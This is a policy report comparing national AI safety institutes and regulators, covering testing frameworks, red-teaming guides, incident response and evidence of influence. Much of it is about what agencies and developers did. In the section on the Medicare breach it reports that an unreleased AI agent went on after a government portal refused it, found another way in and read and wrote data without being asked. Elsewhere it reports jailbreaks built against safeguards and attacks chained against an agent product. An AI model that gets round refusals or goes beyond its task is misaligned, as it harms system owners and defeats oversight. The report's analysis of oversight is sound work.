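Singapore has worked on AI guidance longer than most countries. Its media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched AI Verify in 2022 so companies could show that they manage AI responsibly. IMDA updated it in May 2025 to cover generative AI as well. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 checks under 11 principles, including safety, security, fairness and human oversight.

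Each check lists what a company should do and what evidence it should keep. Under one check on transparency, the company should inform users about matters such as an AI system's purpose, limits and risks. The suggested process is to write a policy on communicating with consumers, which then serves as the evidence. An auditor can quickly verify that the policy exists, but it doesn't prove that any user understood the risks. Separate software tests cover how the system itself behaves.

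Companies that also work in the United States may have to deal with American guidance, so Singapore's IMDA and the US standards agency, NIST, compared their documents. In October 2023 they published their first "crosswalk", a table that matches parts of one document to parts of another (IMDA, 2023). The second, published in May 2025, matches the actions recommended in NIST's generative AI guidance to numbered checks in AI Verify (NIST, 2025). A company that has done the Singaporean checks can use it to see which American recommendations it may have already covered.

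Some of the matches are loose. Thirteen American actions are matched to the same accountability check. Only one is matched to a check on human oversight, and none to a check on reproducibility, although AI Verify has ten of those. A company that followed only the American guidance would therefore still have more to do to complete Singapore's checks. The table lists only code numbers, without explaining how closely the matched items agree, so a company still has to read both documents.

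There is less evidence that companies use AI Verify than that other institutions take it seriously. IMDA consulted companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines on the framework, but that doesn't show that they apply it. NIST's two crosswalks show that another government thought the comparison worth making, although Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* points out that NIST has done the same for several other frameworks. Wael Diab, who chairs SC 42, praised a similar mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

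IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began a pilot in February 2025 that was closer to actual use because it covered the technical testing of generative AI applications. Its findings shaped Singapore's starter kit for such tests, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Continues Efforts to Align International AI Governance Frameworks*. But a successful pilot doesn't show how many companies have completed the framework's checks or changed a product because of them.

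### Japan's evaluation and red-teaming guides

Japan's AI Safety Institute published two guides in September 2024. *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2024), a guide to evaluation perspectives, helps developers and providers of AI systems decide what to test. The other covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to see whether its protections work. In March 2025 the institute extended the evaluation guide to models that handle images and other media, and expanded the red-teaming guide with detailed procedures and sample reports from an exercise on a prototype system. In July 2026 it updated the evaluation guide again to cover AI agents. Publishing a formal standard and revising it twice would normally take much longer than 22 months.

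Companies struggled to turn this advice into tests. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) says this took specialist knowledge and much trial and error. In September 2025 the institute therefore released a free tool with test items and data based on the guides, which companies can adapt to their own systems.

The institute does all this with about 30 full-time and part-time staff. Its report puts the UK institute's staff at about 200, twice the press estimate of roughly 100. Japan's standards team also supports the national committee that deals with SC 42. Team members chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese AI standards, JIS Q 42005 and 42006, holding six meetings for each. Japan is already doing much of what Fort's third model proposes. The institute admits that AI specialists are scarce, that civil service conditions make hiring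 harder, and that working across many organisations slows it down. The government plans to roughly double its staff.

About ten companies joined a task force on the free tool in October 2025. The Japan AI Safety Institute's Japanese summary of the task force's work lists the telecoms company NTT and the AI developer SB Intuitions as members. The task force wants to avoid both unsafe AI and AI that is safe but too inconvenient for anyone to want. In its first year it identified problems with the tool and discussed improvements. This is useful feedback from likely users, but it doesn't show that the companies test their products with the tool.

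More than 30 organisations take part in the institute's working groups on robotics, health care, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard). The health care group produced its own version of the evaluation guide, which the Japan Digital Health Alliance (2026) presented in June. This version is the best sign that the guide is spreading beyond the institute, because hospital suppliers need more specific advice than a general guide can give. But the alliance is a partner in the work, so its interest is not independent evidence that hospitals or suppliers follow the advice.

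The communications ministry's AI security subcommittee used the institute's survey of known attacks on AI systems as reference material, according to the institute's own report. The institute could collect better evidence cheaply by asking companies that download the tool whether they ran it before a launch, what it found and whether they fixed the problem. It could also count the public tenders that require suppliers to follow either guide.

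## Advising government, responding to incidents and working with regulators

An institute with no powers of its own cannot make companies follow its guides or governments take its advice, so it has to work through those that have powers: ministers, cyber and health agencies, departments that buy AI, and regulators. They may all need the same test result, but in different forms.

### From a test result to a decision

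Suppose an institute finds that a new open-weight model takes over a simulated hospital network in 4 of 10 attempts. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%, and the simulated network has no security staff. A minister who hears only "40%" will therefore misunderstand the result. A useful briefing would explain whether any earlier model could do this, how closely the simulation resembles a real hospital, and what the government could decide this week.

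The cyber agency needs more detail, such as which weaknesses the model exploited, whether patches exist and what traces an attack would leave. Health officials know which hospitals still run the vulnerable software, but the institute almost certainly doesn't. All three will therefore usually need to contribute to a warning that a hospital can act on.

In Australia, agencies that already advise the public service issue such warnings. The Australian Signals Directorate drew on the UK institute's Mythos test in April 2026. It updated its guidance on frontier models on 30 April and again on 13 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *cyber security centres inquiry into frontier models and impact on cyber security*. The July update covers harnesses, the software around a model that lets it act as an agent.

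The Department of Home Affairs also issued an advisory for federal agencies, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory*, which warns of a "vulnerability storm" as frontier AI makes old systems and known flaws more dangerous. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, attackers now need hours rather than days, but agencies can protect themselves without buying the most advanced models. They should fix known flaws and replace or isolate old systems. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* lists procurement officers among the advisory's intended readers. An official could give most of this advice without testing any models, but an institute can add an up-to-date judgement of how urgent the advice is, which matters because agencies can't fix everything at once.

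Advice on buying AI has more force when the government makes it a condition of sale. Schwab and colleagues report that Japan's 2026 guideline on procuring generative AI uses check sheets, with a test before release and another after any major model update. In New South Wales, state agencies must use an assessment framework that covers whether they can shut a system down without resistance and whether it shows deception or self-preservation. A department's ordinary IT staff would struggle to assess deception or self-preservation, so an institute could reasonably do it for them.

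A regulator needs evidence that will survive a legal challenge. If it fines a company for weak safeguards, the company's lawyers will ask which version of the model the institute tested, how many times, and whether anyone can repeat the result. The institute therefore has to keep full records of every run and have someone who understands the test and can still explain it a year later.

Financial supervisors are especially useful partners because banks already answer to them. A bank in the United Arab Emirates, for example, risks its licence if it ignores the central bank's guidance. Schwab and colleagues count 55 recommendations on general-purpose AI from bodies with enforcement powers, 15 of them in just four financial documents. An institute may achieve more by persuading a supervisor to add one sentence to such a document than by publishing a long report.

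Britain is moving its institute to the Cabinet Office to try to bring its testers closer to decision-makers. On 12 October, the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were among the bodies behind the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that the plans include legislative changes and new arrangements for responding to incidents.

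### Where advice stops working

A hospital can patch its network and a ministry can cancel a purchase, but neither can retrain the model. If an institute's testers think a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the institute can tell the minister, but in most countries the minister can do little more than contact the company.

A British parliamentary committee reached much the same conclusion in November 2026. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), praises the UK institute's work but points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee lists ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models, require incident reports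 or halt deployment.

The committee also wants the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. This is sensible because testers can estimate how often a model breaks into a network, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide what rate is acceptable.

Advice can fail inside government too. A department may disagree with a warning, or have no money to act on it, and never reply. Ministers could cheaply require departments to answer in writing within a set time. This would show whether a warning had reached someone and what that person had decided, though it would give the institute no power over developers.

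All of this depends on the institute knowing there is a problem. In Australia's most serious AI incident so far, the government found out three months late, from the company responsible.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a public website with statistics on Australia's national health insurance scheme. The agent ran on a model that OpenAI had not released and was doing a research task on the internet, according to the *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). The task concerned government spending on medical services, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz's report *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*.

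The portal refused the agent access several times, but it found another way in. It could then read non-public files and write data to the internal server, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*. The agent also reached other government systems, though reports disagree on how many. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* gives a total of three websites. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that relies here on the Guardian, lists three other systems in addition to the data of Services Australia, which runs the portal.

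The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI's internal review found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy implications minor. The agent's behaviour is more worrying than the files it read, because nobody had asked it to break into anything and it continued after the portal denied it access.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August but didn't tell the government until mid-September, when it emailed a public inbox. HeadTopics reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. OpenAI later apologised for the breach and for its slow response.

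Better testing by the Australian institute would probably not have prevented any of this. An institute can test every model on sale and still learn nothing about an unreleased model that a company uses in its own research. The British committee's list of gaps includes this problem, under controls on what companies do with models internally before release.

On 24 September the government published the terms of a rapid review. The prime minister's department led it, with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, Services Australia and the Australian AI Safety Institute. This is the institute's clearest documented role in the affair. The terms don't show whether it helped with the immediate response to OpenAI's email. By then the breach was three months old, so its staff could have helped most by assessing OpenAI's explanation of why the agent had ignored the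 refusals.

The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, whereas ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes the question as unclear, which seems the better account given that the police never investigated. According to Okaz, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Parliament in October that companies currently decide for themselves whether to report such breaches, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so.

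### Australia's proposed regulator

The breach changed the government's policy quickly. In April, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) presented existing law as the foundation for dealing with AI risks, and the new institute as one of the measures to keep that law up to date. By 25 September the government was considering new laws from 2027, including mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 10 November ministers accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and proposed a new AI safety regulator.

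The recommendations are cautious. One is that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. Another is that officials look at ways to encourage timely reports, including of near misses, for example by protecting companies that come forward. A third is that they consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a new offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. The recommendations create no reporting rule and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government has not published the review's findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

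The ministers' own proposal goes further and would place six duties on every frontier developer that wants to operate in Australia. The table lists them as Bot Mutiny reports them, with an estimate of what each might have changed in June. The estimates are uncertain because the government has not settled the wording. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the incident would have broken the new rules.

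| Proposed duty | Possible effect on the Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment | Might have stopped the agent, or alerted OpenAI before August |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Might have led OpenAI to restrict the agent's use of the internet |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | Notice in August instead of mid-September |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Useful only if it covers unreleased models |
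| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Probably little |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | Probably little |

Rapid notification is the easiest of these duties to write and enforce, but it would have saved only a few weeks. About half of the delay, and possibly more, came before OpenAI knew about the breach. To shorten that part, companies would have to monitor their own agents more closely, and the regulator would need staff who can tell whether they do.

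The AI Safety Institute is supposed to provide that expertise. The ministers' joint statement, quoted by iTnews, says the regulator will work with the institute "to provide technical expertise and oversight". Reports differ on who would test the models. Information Age, citing officials, says the institute would carry out independent safety assessments, while HeadTopics and Okaz say the regulator would. Both could be true if the regulator orders an assessment and the institute's staff carry it out.

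The difference affects funding. The institute's known budget is still the A$29.9 million over four years that the government set before the breach. The passages of the joint statement quoted by iTnews include a promise of expertise but no mention of funds. The institute's small staff would struggle to take on the assessments as well. The regulator could pay the institute for each assessment, or recover the cost from the developer, but the government has yet to explain how it would fund the work.

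The proposal is not yet law. HeadTopics reports that the government's AI standards are due by the end of 2026, and a bill should reach Parliament early in 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung. Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* reports that on 24 November the government still planned to introduce the regulator and the mandatory protections in 2027. Financial penalties will apply, but the government has not set the amounts. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that fines will work on companies this rich and wants their leaders to face criminal liability.

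Home Affairs has also ordered a stocktake of systems across government by March 2027, to find weak configurations that AI agents could exploit. The breached portal was an older system, so the stocktake may do as much to prevent another breach as any duty on OpenAI.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Until November, Australia's position was ordinary. In an August 2026 working paper, Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and bills, accepting only original texts. They looked for four things: assessment of large-scale risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions with some means of detecting breaches, and reporting of serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a result. Outside experts then checked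 the findings for each jurisdiction.

The search found 101 documents with 382 relevant provisions, but only 85 of the provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these binding provisions and Brazil has 18, while ten jurisdictions have none. The UK has 12, all in one law on online safety and one on crime, and none of them places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

Schwab and colleagues count 136 provisions on AI evaluation, including both rules and recommendations, in 16 of 20 jurisdictions. Only six of the provisions are binding, and only four of those require an evaluation. Two of the four, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law, apply to the company that built the model. The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers, which is inconsistent with the paper's own count of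 the Korean article. Even if the Korean article is included, at least 18 of the 20 jurisdictions impose no such duty.

In practice, companies mostly assess themselves. Ninety of the 136 provisions allow or require self-assessment, and only 30 provide for an independent evaluator. Most of the provisions also name a test without defining what counts as failing it, so a developer could run a "safety test", get an alarming result and still comply. An institute could improve such rules without new powers by helping officials specify the threshold, the method and the conditions for a retest.

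Of the 144 bodies that the paper records, 31 were created for AI, and only four of those have enforcement powers: the EU AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill. None of the evaluation institutes, including the AI Office, is responsible for monitoring breaches of the AI prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found.

An institute might be well suited to putting together incident reports from different organisations, a job that no body currently has. Every reporting duty in the study requires one organisation to report on its own model, product or service. Suppose three developers each report an agent that kept going after a website had refused it. Each report might look minor, but together they would suggest a common fault in how companies train agents. To notice the pattern, somebody who understands the models has to read all three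 reports, and a team of 15 could do that.

These figures should be read with some care. They count provisions, so a long document with many weak recommendations adds more to the total than one strong law. The framework borrows partly from the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete than it otherwise might. The study leaves out defence and national security, where some of the strongest powers may be. AI tools helped extract much of the data.

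The paper records what the law requires, which can differ from how people behave. Japan has no binding provisions, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, companies at first resisted a recommendation from the consumer agency, but it led chatbots on commercial sites to identify themselves as AI. The 22% therefore probably understates the pressure on companies that sell to a government or answer to a local regulator. It is a better guide to the pressure on a frontier developer abroad, which may not sell to that government or answer to its regulator.

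### The European exception

Of the twenty, only the EU has an evaluation body that can act on its findings. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (red teaming). It must also reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office, using the powers in Articles 91 to 93. The Office can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access through a programming interface or to the source code. It can then require the company to comply with the law, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3%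 of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The table compares these powers with those of the UK institute and with the Australian proposal.

| Power | UK institute | Australia's proposed regulator | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require companies to report incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a model tested without the developer's agreement | No | Yes, if Parliament passes the duty to allow evaluation | Yes, under certain conditions |
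| Order a company to change or withdraw a model | No | Not yet specified | Yes |
| Penalise a company | No | Yes, amount not yet specified | Yes |

Even the European system leaves much of the testing to the developer. The most detailed instructions are in a code of practice, which binds only the companies that signed it. Signatories also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, with some exceptions, such as for a model at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed. Schwab and colleagues note that a company can use the code to show that it complies with the law, but only a harmonised standard, a technical standard the EU has formally adopted for this purpose, would create a legal presumption of compliance. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models.

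It is too early to judge the new powers by their results, because the Office has had them for only a few months and enforcement usually begins with requests for documents, which neither side has to announce. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 in September doesn't show whether the powers work, since the talks began before the powers applied and ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act. A clearer test would be a case in which a developer refused to give the Office access to a model and the Office insisted.

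### Whether testers should also enforce

Australia plans to keep its institute separate from its regulator, while the EU has put both jobs in one office. The main argument for separation is that a developer that wants help may be less willing to show testers an unreleased model, or to admit that its safeguards failed, if the same people can fine it. Pralle and colleagues worry about this at the German institute, because two enforcement authorities run it. The access that institutes have now is voluntary, so it also depends on companies seeing some benefit in it.

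Keeping testing separate from regulation also lets an institute act quickly. With no enforcement procedures to follow, it can warn a cyber agency the day after running a test. Separation also avoids a conflict of interest when testers cause incidents themselves. If the UK institute were a regulator, it would have had to investigate its own July cyber test.

The argument for putting testing and regulation in one body is that cooperation is unreliable. Testers who can demand access to a model don't need to keep its developer happy, so they have less reason to soften a report. Their findings can lead straight to an order, without another agency having to understand them first. A single body also needs only one team of specialists, which helps a country that can barely staff one.

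The Medicare breach offers some support to each side. OpenAI was free to choose when to report and took weeks, which counts against the idea that a voluntary system makes companies candid. But the government had not noticed the breach and might never have known about it without OpenAI's email. Harsh penalties could make the next company slower to look for such incidents, or less willing to classify what it finds as one.

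Australia's review recommended both an offence of failing to prevent harm, which would give a company's lawyers a reason to advise silence, and protections for reporting, which would give them a reason to advise disclosure. The model for those protections is Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what the government can do with information that companies volunteer about a cyber incident. India has gone further to encourage candour by planning a national incident database in which reports carry no threat of a penalty. A reasonable compromise for Australia might be to protect companies that report within a few days and reserve penalties for those that hide an incident or take no reasonable care.

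Legal power also has limits in a small market. If a developer refused an evaluation, Australia's last resort would be to keep its models out of the country, which would hurt the Australian businesses that use them. The developer's home government might also object. The threat would be more credible if Australia asked for the same evidence as the EU, because a company could then satisfy both with one set of tests.

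On balance, most middle powers seem better off keeping the institute separate from the regulator, provided the regulator can order a test and the institute can carry it out. Without such a regulator, a separate institute keeps its good relations with developers but has nobody to refer a serious finding to, which is roughly Britain's position now.

The institute and the regulator would need to agree in advance on what information passes between them. A developer should know before a test begins whether it is voluntary research, from which the institute would report only serious dangers, or an official assessment, which the regulator would receive in full. A large institute could give the two kinds of work to different teams. In an institute of 15 people, the same engineers would do both, and during an official assessment they would still know what a company had told them in confidence in earlier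 research. A small institute can't realistically restrict which of its staff know such information, so the law would have to restrict how the regulator can use it.

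## What the record shows about size, access and influence

An institute without powers has to show its influence through what others did after it reported, whereas a regulator can point to its own fines and orders. Most of the public evidence comes from the institutes themselves and the companies they test. It suggests that money matters less for getting early access to models than for the kinds of test an institute can build.

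### Four tests of influence

An institute has influence if a developer changes a model or its safeguards after the institute tests it, if a government acts on the institute's advice, or if other organisations adopt its tools, tests or standards. Developers continuing to give it models before release is a fourth sign. Early access is mostly a means to the other three, but worth recording separately because developers can withdraw it at any time.

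When a developer releases a new model, it may publish a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks. The best proof of a changed safeguard is a system card that credits the institute and describes the change. Ideally the institute then retests the model and confirms that the fix works. Official claims are often much vaguer. In *Artificial Intelligence: National Security*, a written answer of March 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the UK institute had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies fixed before release, but gave no count or list. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's then director, Beaumont (2025), reported dozens of vulnerabilities from biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, and 62,000 from an exercise on AI agents with the security firm Grey Swan. These figures are so far apart that they must measure different things, and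 neither shows how many problems a developer fixed.

A warning, purchasing rule or law that cites an institute's work would be evidence that the government acted on its advice. But a citation can exaggerate the institute's influence, because ministers like to have technical support for decisions they have already made. Secrecy makes an institute's influence look smaller than it is. The UK institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, according to The Indian Express, so its most useful advice may not appear in the public record.

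Official accounts provide little evidence of influence. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT, the science ministry that then hosted the UK institute, named the *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a key achievement. But publishing a report doesn't prove that anyone used it, and the ministry's only indicator for that area of its work was the share of adults who had encountered potentially harmful content online.

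Adoption is easier to check because users can confirm it themselves, as Apollo Research did when it explained why it switched to the UK institute's Inspect software. Download figures and lists of partners are weaker evidence, since an organisation can download a tool and never run it.

System cards are again better evidence of early access than an institute's own totals. The UK AI Security Institute's count of more than 30 tested models combines tests from before and after release, and a running total can't fall when a developer refuses access. Institutes may also overstate their access. The UK institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The Indian Express reports that its researchers get no information about how the top models are trained. Both accounts could be partly true if companies share some methods and withhold others.

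### What developers changed after tests

The clearest case involves the US centre, which worked with OpenAI in July 2025 on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. The centre found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer in that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

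Early access to the product helped the team understand its design, but the team attacked the version that was already public. Testing a product after release can therefore still lead to a fix. This is encouraging for institutes that can test only public products, though few of them have a team that knows both network security and AI this well.

The UK institute's work with OpenAI took longer and required much deeper access. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, the institute repeatedly attacked the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI supplied prototypes of those safeguards, versions of the model with some of them removed, and the conversation monitor's reasoning records. It also switched off the bans that would have stopped an ordinary attacker. The two teams met about once a week.

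The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product changes, others to better enforcement of OpenAI's policies or more training for its filters. According to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a general way past them now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have caught a real attacker.

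Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the filters that protect models such as Claude Opus 4. British and American testers found several ways past the filters, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched some individually, but one led it to restructure the whole system, the most far-reaching of the documented changes. Anthropic doesn't specify which country's team found that weakness, so neither institute can claim sole credit for the result.

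The main case from 2026 has a less clear outcome. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, the UK institute developed a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. This took six hours of expert work and is probably the test The Indian Express described. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. In the model's system card, OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks from a separate set of outside tests. The case shows that OpenAI responded to the institute's finding, but not that it fixed the problem.

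These accounts are not independent of one another. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST, the US centre's parent agency, both referred readers to the companies' own posts when describing the 2025 work. Companies choose which cases to publish and probably prefer those that end in a fix. But OpenAI also published the untidy GPT-5.5 result, and the institutes could have contradicted false claims about their work.

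It is harder to know what would have happened without the institutes. OpenAI put its 2025 biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other tests, and for GPT-5.6 it spent over 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for general jailbreaks. It would probably have found some of the flaws the institutes found anyway. The AI Security Institute reports that, for some kinds of request, two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them. Outside testers may deserve part of the credit for such improvements, but the figure alone can't show how much.

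All the documented changes were to safeguards or products. None was a decision to delay or withdraw a model, so these cases are not evidence that an institute can slow or redirect AI development.

### Seven bodies compared

The table applies the four tests to seven bodies. "Unclear" means that the question is open, not that the institute has had no effect.

| Body | A developer changed something after a test | A government acted on its advice | Others adopted its work | Early access to models |
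|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Yes: OpenAI and Anthropic safeguards | Yes: national cyber agency's warnings | Yes: Inspect | Yes, with an interruption in 2026 |
| US centre | Yes: ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic's filters jointly with the UK | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, including GPT-5.5 |
| Canadian institute | No public evidence | Minister asked for its advice; no public result | Unclear | Saw OpenAI's safety protocols; no public evidence of unreleased models |
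| Singapore | Unclear | Unclear | Yes: methods and software in joint tests | Unclear |
| Japan | Unclear | Partly: a ministry panel used its survey of attacks | Partly: a health care version of its guide | Unclear |
| Australia | Unclear | Partly: it contributed to the Medicare review | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU AI Office | Unclear | Not comparable, because it enforces the law itself | Partly: companies signed the code of practice | Unclear; a separate EU agency got Mythos 5 late |

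The British entry for government action rests partly on the December 2026 test in which two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated network. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to take systems off the internet where they can, fix flaws within hours and disconnect old systems that they can't maintain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. None of this advice was new, as Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged, but the test made it more urgent. The agency had helped review the test's design, so it was partly acting on its own work.

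Other governments have copied the British institute as well as its software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that similar organisations abroad have often had British help. The Indian Express reports that the British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, met government leaders in Australia the year before Australia's institute opened. The visit doesn't prove that Leung changed anyone's mind, especially since Australia had already promised in Seoul to create an institute.

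Seven bodies are too few for firm conclusions, and the oldest institutes are only about three years old. An institute may have several "unclear" entries in its row because it is new, secretive or little covered by the English-language press. Most of the institutes also have no outside audit that compares their findings with what developers or ministers did next. Even the British parliamentary committee that praised the UK institute was assessing the government's whole approach to AI, not checking individual results.

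An institute could make its influence much easier to judge by publishing four numbers a year: how many findings it sent to developers, how many the developers answered, how many they fixed and how many fixes it retested. This would reveal no dangerous details, and even a small institute could afford it.

### Separating money from other causes

The US centre has about a ninth of the UK institute's budget. Yet before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave both bodies a near-final version and another that refused fewer cyber requests. The most likely reason is that the centre belongs to the government with the most power over OpenAI. OpenAI also has its own interest in this arrangement, since it wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems and hopes that a single national regime will emerge from the state laws.

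A middle power can't copy that advantage, but home jurisdiction may not be the only reason for the American centre's access. OpenAI praised the American team's skill, and the centre did its 2025 work in partnership with the UK institute, so it may have benefited from British money. Similar access also doesn't mean the two did the same amount of work. For GPT-5.5, the UK institute tested the cyber safeguards as well as the model's abilities.

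The dispute over Mythos 5.1 is a cleaner comparison because it involves the same institute at two points in time. In April 2026, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the first Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In September, it did not get Mythos 5.1, so the same annual budget and a good record were not enough to secure access.

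American policy is the most obvious cause, but Anthropic gave no reason, and the institute's own testing incident in July is another possible cause. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the institute regained access in October to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute's resources may have helped, so the dispute doesn't show that money was useless.

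Singapore and Australia have more similar budgets, at roughly US$8 million and US$5 million a year. Singapore set up its research centre in 2022 and later specialised in testing applications and languages. Australia announced its institute in late 2025 and gave it a broad remit. Singapore's methods have spread further, which supports the case for starting early and specialising, but because Singapore did both, it is unclear from this comparison which mattered more. Singapore also had a regulator that already worked on AI testing, while Australia's institute has had only about a year to produce results.

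Comparing Japan with Singapore may help separate the effect of starting early from the effect of specialising. Japan's institute opened a few months before Singapore designated its own, and it chose to write broad guidance rather than specialise. Most known uses of its guides are in Japan. This is weak evidence that specialising helped Singapore abroad, but Japan wrote its guides largely for Japanese companies, so international use may be the wrong measure of their success.

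The EU has strong legal powers but has so far gained access late. Its cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 about three months after launch, while the UK institute, which can't compel developers to provide access, had pre-release access to earlier Anthropic models. This suggests that a good relationship with a developer can secure access sooner than a law can. However, the EU AI Office's powers are new, the cybersecurity agency can't use them, and American export controls also complicated the talks over access.

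European law may also change models without any test by an institute. Schwab and colleagues discuss two opposing views. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the extra documents, so the rules change little elsewhere. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and companies that signed will follow them worldwide because separate versions for each market would cost too much. If the second view is right, the EU may have more influence over models than any of the voluntary institutes, and most of that influence would not appear in a record of test results.

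Canada's dealings with OpenAI show that political pressure can secure a safety pledge from a company without any testing. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had known about the attacker's disturbing conversations with ChatGPT since the previous June but had not told the police. Solomon summoned the company's safety team to Ottawa, and OpenAI pledged stronger protocols the same week, according to The Logic.

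After meeting OpenAI's Sam Altman again, Solomon said he would ask the Canadian institute to examine the company's report on its new systems (BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). By April, Solomon said, the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report (Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). The institute does not appear to have published that report.

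OpenAI had therefore promised changes before the institute reviewed anything. A minister backed by public anger got a quick response, although press coverage and fear of lawsuits may have mattered as much as the summons. The promise also concerned when a company should call the police, a policy question to which a minister can demand a better answer without technical help. But the minister would probably need an institute to find out whether the new system recognises dangerous users without reporting many harmless ones.

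### Is there a minimum size?

Money has little to do with access, but the UK institute's December test partly supports the claim that an institute below some minimum size is useless. The simulated network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post. Help Net Security reports that an American security company, SpecterOps, helped to build it. Once the network existed, a typical run of the newer OpenAI model cost only $168. Almost any institute could pay for the runs, but a team of 15 would struggle to build the network.

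The test had two problems that money did not prevent. A model solved it the first time the institute used it, and a badly configured router gave the models an easier starting position than the testers had intended.

The published budgets may understate the gap between Britain and the others. Besides its £66 million a year, the AI Security Institute has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. It shares that computing with other users, but a small institute might have to buy or rent any similar capacity.

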